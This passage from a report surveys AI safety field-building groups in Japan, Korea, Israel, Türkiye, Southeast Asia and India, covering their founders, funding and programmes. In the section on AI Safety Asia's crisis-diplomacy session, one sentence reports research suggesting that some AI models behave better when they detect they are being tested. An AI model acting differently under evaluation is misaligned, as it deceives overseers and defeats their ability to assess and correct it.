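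TAIS moved to Oxford in 2026, which Koskinen attributed partly to the lack of a funded community in Tokyo. About a dozen of Koskinen's contacts had come to Japan from abroad, done independent safety research for six months, failed to find funding and left the field. Volunteers have still run around 80 events in a year.

Koskinen explained in the EA Forum version of the post that Japan's state AI safety institute has a budget of about $56 million but runs no grant programmes. Public money for outside safety research goes through schemes designed for companies and consortia. Koskinen therefore wants to set up a Japanese nonprofit to apply once to foreign funders on behalf of everyone and pass the money on. Some people cannot legally or practically accept foreign grants themselves, so the nonprofit would help them even if it raised no extra money.

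Koskinen estimated that $2.1 million would raise the number of paid full-time posts in Japan from 2.5 to 44 in 2027. That is about $50,000 per new post, less than Koskinen's $60,000 figure for employing a mid-career researcher, so many of the recruits would have to be junior or other funding would have to cover part of the cost. Koskinen disclosed running one of the groups that would benefit. Rogers had earlier written that AI Safety Tokyo needed people's time more than money, although money would have bought some of that time.

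Koskinen also found that politicians and the public had barely heard of existential risks from AI. If that is right, ALIGN has not met the goal Takahashi set in 2024, at least outside universities.

### Korea: a state institute and a representative

No independent field-building group is confirmed in Korea, at a university or elsewhere, so there are no founders to name. A group that works only in Korean could still exist.

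Korea has a state-backed AI Safety Institute, which opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. Its first head was Kim Myuhng-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024). Kim had written an early Korean declaration on AI ethics and helped with the country's AI Basic Act. The institute's undated *AISI Leadership* page still lists Kim as director.

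The institute researches risks such as misuse and loss of control. When it opened, 24 companies, universities and research bodies joined a consortium to work with it on research, policy and evaluation. They included Naver, Kakao, Seoul National University and KAIST, Korea's leading science and technology university. The consortium does some of what a field-building group does by connecting people who can work on safety, but its members are organizations, so a student curious about alignment cannot just join.

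Kim said the institute would help Korean companies reduce risks that could make them less competitive globally, and would not regulate them. An independent group would be freer to study risks that the companies would rather not discuss.

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has a representative in Korea, Scott Choi. According to the institute's *Scott Choi* profile, Choi spent 27 years in IT, supply chains and online platforms, and now talks to government and companies about AI safety. Choi has not founded an AI safety organization, but someone with those contacts would be useful to any new Korean group.

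### David Manheim and ALTER

David Manheim began setting up the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) in 2021. In mid-2022, ALTER announced that it had launched, secured funding and incorporated as an *amutah*, an Israeli nonprofit association. The exact launch and incorporation dates are unconfirmed.

ALTER originally planned to interest Israeli academics in preventing catastrophic risks. It would hold a conference on AI safety in mid-October 2022 with a joint centre of the University of Haifa and the Technion, Israel's main technical university. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, would be a keynote speaker. Programmes and grants would follow for Israelis who wanted to enter the field. It is unconfirmed how the conference went or whether ALTER ran introductory courses.

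ALTER's early funding came from effective altruist funds, and the FTX Future Fund promised to cover most of its operations for 18 months. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind that fund, collapsed in November 2022. The amount ALTER received from the grant is unconfirmed.

By the end of 2024, policy and standards had become ALTER's main work. ALTER wrote that war and a lack of money had slowed its support for Israeli researchers, and that it was still discussing whether to restart its coworking days. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had rejected its application in the main funding round, and one of the fund's advisers said that Israel was not a priority country. ALTER replied that its policy work was almost entirely international. Nearly all the income it expected for 2025 was from research contracts.

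The change was complete by 2026. In its update that year, ALTER described Manheim's work on a nearly final international standard for human oversight of AI. The standard is meant to stop companies from claiming that they have oversight just because a person is nominally "in the loop". ALTER had also pressed for another document, on risks from generative AI, to include loss of control and bioterrorism. Neither document would bind anyone directly, but governments and courts often look to such standards when deciding whether a company has behaved responsibly. The work is slow but has a plausible route to influence, and one small organization can do it without a large AI safety field in Israel.

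Vanessa Kosoy works on the mathematical theory of alignment, and the 2022 FTX money included a grant to hire a researcher for this agenda. In 2024 ALTER began employing Kosoy under a contract with Safeguarded AI, a British government programme. Kosoy's team, CoRAL, is now separate from ALTER in practice and has its own funding until about the end of 2027, though ALTER still pays Kosoy's salary and does some of the administration. ALTER's funding should last until the end of 2028 if its latest grants are finalized.

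Field-building in Israel also includes an AI Safety Prize for research done in the country. ALTER had chosen a winner by the 2026 update and planned to announce the winner at an Israeli AI conference. The name is unconfirmed.

### Did ALTER influence Demis Hassabis?

In its 2026 update, ALTER cited a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a new AI institution as an example of its own "likely impact". Language models had estimated a 40% probability that ALTER's 2025 paper *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* informed the proposal, directly or indirectly.

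A language model can detect similar recommendations in two texts, but it can't establish what Hassabis or his advisers read unless someone has written about it. Similar proposals can also come from the same earlier source, and people have suggested standards bodies for AI many times. "Directly or indirectly" is so broad that dozens of papers could all meet the test.

ALTER gave the 40% figure without naming the models or the question it asked them. A fairer test would also give the same models other papers on AI standards and auditing, without revealing which one belonged to the person asking. If several of those papers also scored around 40%, the figure would reflect only the subject's popularity. A citation, a meeting or a statement from someone who worked on the proposal would be better evidence, but none of these is confirmed. Even taken at face value, 40% means that the paper probably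 had no influence. The claim adds almost nothing to the case for ALTER, whose part in the oversight standard is much easier to check.

### AI Safety Türkiye

Berke Çelik and Bengüsu Özcan founded AI Safety Türkiye in 2023, according to its *About* page. They wanted a meeting point for people in Turkey concerned about long-term risks from AI, and later broadened its scope to include present-day harms. Volunteers run the organization, which had no legal entity in February 2025. Whether it has incorporated since is unconfirmed.

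Çelik probably leads AI Safety Türkiye now. The group's *Our Team* page lists Çelik as co-founder and director and Özcan as co-founder, but its *Bengüsu Özcan* page, on another version of the site, calls Özcan "co-founder and director". Neither page is dated, but when the group held a session at a 2025 effective altruism conference in Istanbul, its *Effective Altruism Summit* (2025) announcement described Özcan only as co-founder.

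Both founders have jobs elsewhere. Çelik directs a development programme at Global Policy Research Group. Özcan researches the governance of advanced AI from Istanbul for a Brussels think tank and has a master's degree in social data science from Columbia University, according to the Center for Future Generations' *Bengüsu Özcan* profile. Their group publishes a blog and a newsletter, holds events, and has signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal to governments for binding limits on the most dangerous uses of AI.

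## India, Southeast Asia and the region-wide AI Safety Asia

AI Safety Türkiye and AI Safety Tokyo depend on volunteers. AI Safety Asia (AISA) has paid positions and works mainly with government officials, mostly in Southeast Asia. India's founders teach students and software engineers, and have far less money than AISA.

### Edward Tsoi, Lyantoniette Chua and Supheakmungkol Sarin

Edward Tsoi Mang Hin, AISA's chief executive, led the Asia-Pacific business of a late-stage startup and served on the board of Amnesty International Hong Kong, according to the World Economic Forum's *Tsoi Mang Hin* profile. He also founded Connecting Myanmar, a Hong Kong charity that has supported education in Myanmar since 2011.

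Supheakmungkol Sarin is a technologist who grew up in Cambodia after the genocide. He worked at Google on technology for 35 languages with few digital resources and led data and AI work at the World Economic Forum, according to Tech Policy Press's *Supheakmungkol Sarin*.

Lyantoniette Chua was chief editor of *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (2025) and wrote it with Philip Tham of AISA and Chinasa T. Okolo of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The report and the programme of its launch event, Brookings' *AI safety governance in Southeast Asia* (2025), both call Chua and Tsoi co-founders but give Sarin only the title of executive director. Other profiles call Sarin a co-founder. He may have joined after the other two, or the 2025 documents may have left out his second title to save space.

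| Co-founder | Title in August 2025 | Latest title |
|---|---|---|
| Edward Tsoi | Co-founder | Co-founder and chief executive (online in May 2026) |
| Lyantoniette Chua | Co-founder; executive director for strategic futures and global affairs | Unconfirmed since August 2025 |
| Supheakmungkol Sarin | Executive director | Co-founder and chief research officer (online in June 2026) |

AISA therefore seems to have had two executive directors at once in 2025, which explains some of the confusion. Sarin has probably become chief research officer since then, but the page that gives him this title is undated, and The Org's *Supheakmungkol Sarin*, a staff profile, still listed him as executive director in December 2025. Alejandro Reyes, an adjunct professor at the University of Hong Kong, was chief strategy officer by February 2026.

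AISA gives its founding year as 2024 and was holding policy roundtables by September of that year. Its incorporation date and country of registration are unconfirmed. Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *AI Safety Asia (AISA)*, places it in Manila, but AISA issued a March 2026 press release from Hong Kong and advertises remote jobs. Luminate's 2025 grant went through the DotAsia Foundation, perhaps because AISA could not yet receive the money itself. Registered nonprofits also use such arrangements, so the grant does not show whether AISA was incorporated at the time.

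### The report with Brookings

AISA divides its work into convening, research and training. The clearest example of its research is the Brookings report, in which Chua and colleagues argued that the United States, China and Europe are writing the rules for AI because they have most of the computing power, talent and money. Southeast Asia has more than 700 million people and is adopting digital technology quickly, but has little say in those rules. Chua and colleagues wanted the region to speak up before the rules became hard to change.

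They examined the ten countries then in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), plus Timor-Leste. All the governments recognized AI was important but differed on what to do about it. They had generally tried to balance safety with business, and had benefited from seeing how other countries regulated first. Many lacked good data, strong cybersecurity and enough skilled staff.

The report made ten recommendations. ASEAN should make national rules compatible without making them identical, and its members should cooperate on training, research and catastrophic risks. Individual governments should carry out their existing policies better and prepare for risks from the most advanced AI. The "Southeast Asian way" also includes open-source safety tools and language models suited to the region's languages and cultures. This is practical because a safeguard that works in English may fail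 in Khmer or Tagalog.

Compatible rules are easier for governments to accept than identical ones, but they would give the region less influence over AI companies. The region's digital economy could be worth almost $1 trillion by 2030, so a company would have a strong reason to meet a single ASEAN safety requirement, but less reason to take eleven loosely related sets of rules seriously. Even voluntary coordination has been slow. ASEAN had still not endorsed a March 2025 roadmap for responsible AI when Chua and colleagues published their report.

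The evidence came from six roundtables held between September 2024 and March 2025. The country profiles summarized points from these discussions and did not cover every policy. Contributors included officials from Brunei, Cambodia, the Philippines, Singapore and Timor-Leste. Few AI safety groups have such access to officials, but officials are probably less critical of their own governments than some outsiders would be.

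One reviewer was Lee Shi Hao, AISA's former insight and technical lead. Lee is presumably the Shi Hao Lee whose proposal for a Southeast Asian policy hub raised no money on Manifund.

### Crisis diplomacy in New Delhi

AISA's best-documented attempt at convening was a session on "AI crisis diplomacy" at the India AI Impact Summit. Its funding proposal, *AI Crisis Convening at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, argued that AI incidents can cross borders quickly, while governments have few ways to coordinate a response. Senior officials would already be in New Delhi, so AISA could bring them together cheaply.

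The $60,000 minimum included $30,000 for staff and contractors, $27,500 for activities and $2,500 for overheads. It would pay for a 55-minute session, two or three private follow-up calls with interested governments, and a short confidential memo. Another $40,000 would help pay for a reception to launch the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Although AISA was raising money on a crowdfunding site, one specialist donor, JueYan Zhang of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, offered the full $100,000.

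The closed-door session took place on 17 February 2026. AISA's partners were the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Participants discussed three imaginary crises. In one, a deepfake damages relations between two countries before anyone can show that it is fake. In another, an AI-assisted cyberattack spreads across borders. In the last, an autonomous system hosted in one country runs infrastructure in another and affects a third.

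AI Safety Asia (2026) drew two main arguments from the discussion. Governments already cooperate during pandemics and cyberattacks, so they may not need a whole new diplomatic system for AI, but they lack regular contact between the people who test AI models. Testers who have worked together can call each other in a crisis and check the facts before the situation escalates. Singapore and Korea have begun this work with joint tests of AI agents. But testers can only establish what a model can do. Finding out who released a deepfake or launched an attack usually takes intelligence agencies, or companies willing to share their records.

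AISA also rejected the claim that AI changes too fast to regulate. Governments set acceptable levels of risk for aircraft, nuclear power and medicines, and require evidence that products meet them. AISA wants the same for AI. The comparison is a good argument against waiting for the technology to stop changing before regulating it. It is weaker as a guide to what regulators can do now, because Neo Research's results suggest that some AI models, unlike aircraft, might behave better when they detect that they are being tested.

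AISA had promised a "ministerial-level" session and listed Nezar Patria, Indonesia's vice minister for digital affairs, as a confirmed speaker. His name does not appear on the registration form, AI Safety Asia's *AI Crisis Diplomacy*, or in the press release, and neither document lists another minister. The speakers on the form still included several senior people:

- Wan Sie Lee of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority
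- Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, by video
- Azizjon Azimi, who chairs Tajikistan's AI council
- Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard, Denmark's technology ambassador
- Yuko Harayama, who leads a Tokyo centre supporting the Global Partnership on AI
- Stuart Russell

No listed speaker represented the government of China, the United States or India. A serious AI crisis would probably involve a Chinese or American model, so the two governments with the most useful information were missing from the panel.

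AISA's stated goal was to be developing three or four concrete proposals with governments or institutions afterwards, at least one of them with a senior decision-maker's support. The press release does not mention any proposals, commitments or follow-up calls. It came out on 2 March, one day before AISA was due to finish the memo and schedule the calls, so the omission is only weak evidence of failure. Later developments are unconfirmed. The reception took place on 18 February at the Canadian High Commission, with Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the scientific report.

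### Training officials

AISA's main training programme began with AISA Scholars, a 12-week pilot fellowship for junior researchers and government staff. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AISA Governance Academy* (2025) describes a wider plan to train policy researchers and more senior civil servants across ASEAN, starting in the Philippines and Indonesia. By May 2026, the effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board* listed a project manager position for AISA's governance courses.

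Training civil servants avoids a problem seen in Japan, where people learn about AI safety and then cannot find paid work in it. Civil servants already have salaries and may soon have to write AI policy. But they often change posts, and may move to a department that has nothing to do with AI.

AISA has also designed workshops in which leaders plan for AI disasters. The Paris Peace Forum's *RAISE SEA* (2025) describes a platform that uses AI to model scenarios such as an arms race, mass job losses or an accident caused by a misaligned system. Participants would then write "preparedness playbooks" for Southeast Asia. It is unconfirmed whether any government has adopted one.

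AISA says it has engaged more than 2,000 AI governance professionals in 16 Asian countries since 2024. "Engaged" could mean completing a 12-week fellowship or attending one webinar, and the figure does not separate the two. AISA also does not say whether someone who came to three events counts once or three times. The figure does not measure what people learned, whether they moved into AI safety or whether any policy changed. The number of AISA Scholars who finished the course and now work on AI policy would be more useful, but it is unconfirmed.

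AISA may be extending its work beyond Southeast Asia. In September 2026 the *Opportunities Board* listed an opening for a Head of Frontier AI Risk at AISA, preferably based in Japan, South Korea, Singapore or Indonesia. A hire in Seoul would give AISA a presence in a country with no confirmed independent field-building group. The result of the search is unconfirmed.

AISA's founders are much easier to trace than those of the region's local groups. The founders of five smaller organizations are unconfirmed: AI Safety Nepal; AnToàn.AI and the Hanoi AI Safety Network in Vietnam; and AI Safety Diliman and WhiteBox Research in the Philippines.

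### Aditya Raj and AI Safety India

Aditya Raj founded AI Safety India, probably in early 2025. The earliest dated evidence is a course announcement from 28 April, AI Safety India's *Fundamentals of Safe AI (Phase 1)* (2025), in which the organization called itself "a new initiative". Raj had already started an effective altruism group at the National Institute of Technology in Agartala, in northeastern India, and run two introductory courses there with 20 people in each.

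AI Safety India planned to start a new online course on 1 June 2025, free and open to people anywhere in the world. Participants would meet in groups of five to ten for eight weeks of core material, followed by a two-week supervised project. *Fundamentals of Safe AI*, the organization's funding proposal, said that existing introductory courses taught theory but rarely gave people practical skills. The organizers therefore added weekly coding exercises and small projects, and hoped to prepare more than 100 people to begin research.

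The course was the first of three phases. The second would be an in-person research fellowship in India, similar to MATS and ARENA. It would be much harder for a volunteer team to organize than the course, because it would need experienced mentors. The third phase would help participants write and submit papers.

AI Safety India asked for at least $6,710 and ideally $34,210, with the larger amount including pay for facilitators and organizers. It raised nothing on Manifund. The minimum was slightly below BlueDot's average grant, so the size of the request was probably not the problem. The problem may have been the minimum budget, which set aside $3,000 for two competing video-call services and $2,000 for transcription but nothing for the people teaching the course. The organizers also admitted they were already "sort of Overloaded".

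It is unconfirmed whether the course ran as planned, how many people finished it, and what happened to the later phases. As of October 2026, Raj's EA Forum profile still lists Raj as founder, and no other head is confirmed.

### Aditya Arpitha Prasad and SAAR

Raj is easy to confuse with Aditya Arpitha Prasad, who also builds the AI safety field in India. Prasad's undated EA Forum profile describes a job coordinating alignment field-building at EA India, with support from the Centre for Effective Altruism's programme for community builders. AI Safety India also lists an adviser called Aditya Prasad, a doctoral student at the Indian Institute of Science. It is unconfirmed whether he is the EA India field-builder.

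The founder, founding date and current head of Safety & Alignment Research India (SAAR) are unconfirmed.

### Ankur Pandey, Soumya Jain and a fellowship for builders

Ankur Pandey has founded three AI and software companies. He started one of India's earliest large rationalist communities in 2010 and attended a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organization, in 2013. More recently he organized an AI safety mixer at the India AI Impact Summit. Soumya Jain worked in product management and data science before moving into AI governance. She manages research for a mentoring programme at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub and has judged a hackathon for AI safety projects from the Global South.

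Together they planned a fellowship for people who would rather build software than write papers. In *AI Safety for Builders*, Pandey and Jain (2026) argued that many useful safety ideas never get beyond a paper or prototype, while skilled engineers who want to help lack a suitable project or team. India has many such engineers but a small AI safety community, so the organizers planned to focus recruitment there while accepting applicants from anywhere.

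The pilot would last four weeks and take 20 to 25 people, who would work online in small teams. Mentors would define the projects, and each team would produce something open-source, such as a safety test, a dataset or a monitoring tool. The funder grantmaking.ai gave $10,000, half of it for computing and software. Organizers would receive $2,000 for their time.

Each fellow would work 8 to 12 hours a week, or 32 to 48 hours in total, which is enough for a team to build a prototype but probably too little to make it reliable. Pandey and Jain recognized that people might demonstrate a good prototype and then forget about it. They hoped that an organization would adopt the best projects or that volunteers would maintain them. The number of tools still in use six months later would be a better test of the fellowship than the number presented on the final day. Whether the pilot has taken place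 is unconfirmed.

### New groups in Ahmedabad and Delhi

The AI Safety and Alignment Group Ahmedabad brings together researchers, investors and people who work on policy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Its newsletter, Mann Acharya's *SAGA*, launched in mid-June 2026. Acharya probably founded the group, but this is unconfirmed.

RedArc Labs, whose founders are unconfirmed, runs lectures and reading sessions around Delhi. In *Grant to establish an AI safety lab and fellowship from India*, it proposed to study attacks on AI systems, including in settings with several agents, and to publish five or six pieces of research in six months. RedArc said most fellowships it had seen were in London or Berkeley, which Indian students often struggle to attend, and it wants to offer one closer to home. Raj's second phase had the same purpose, but neither fellowship is confirmed to have started.
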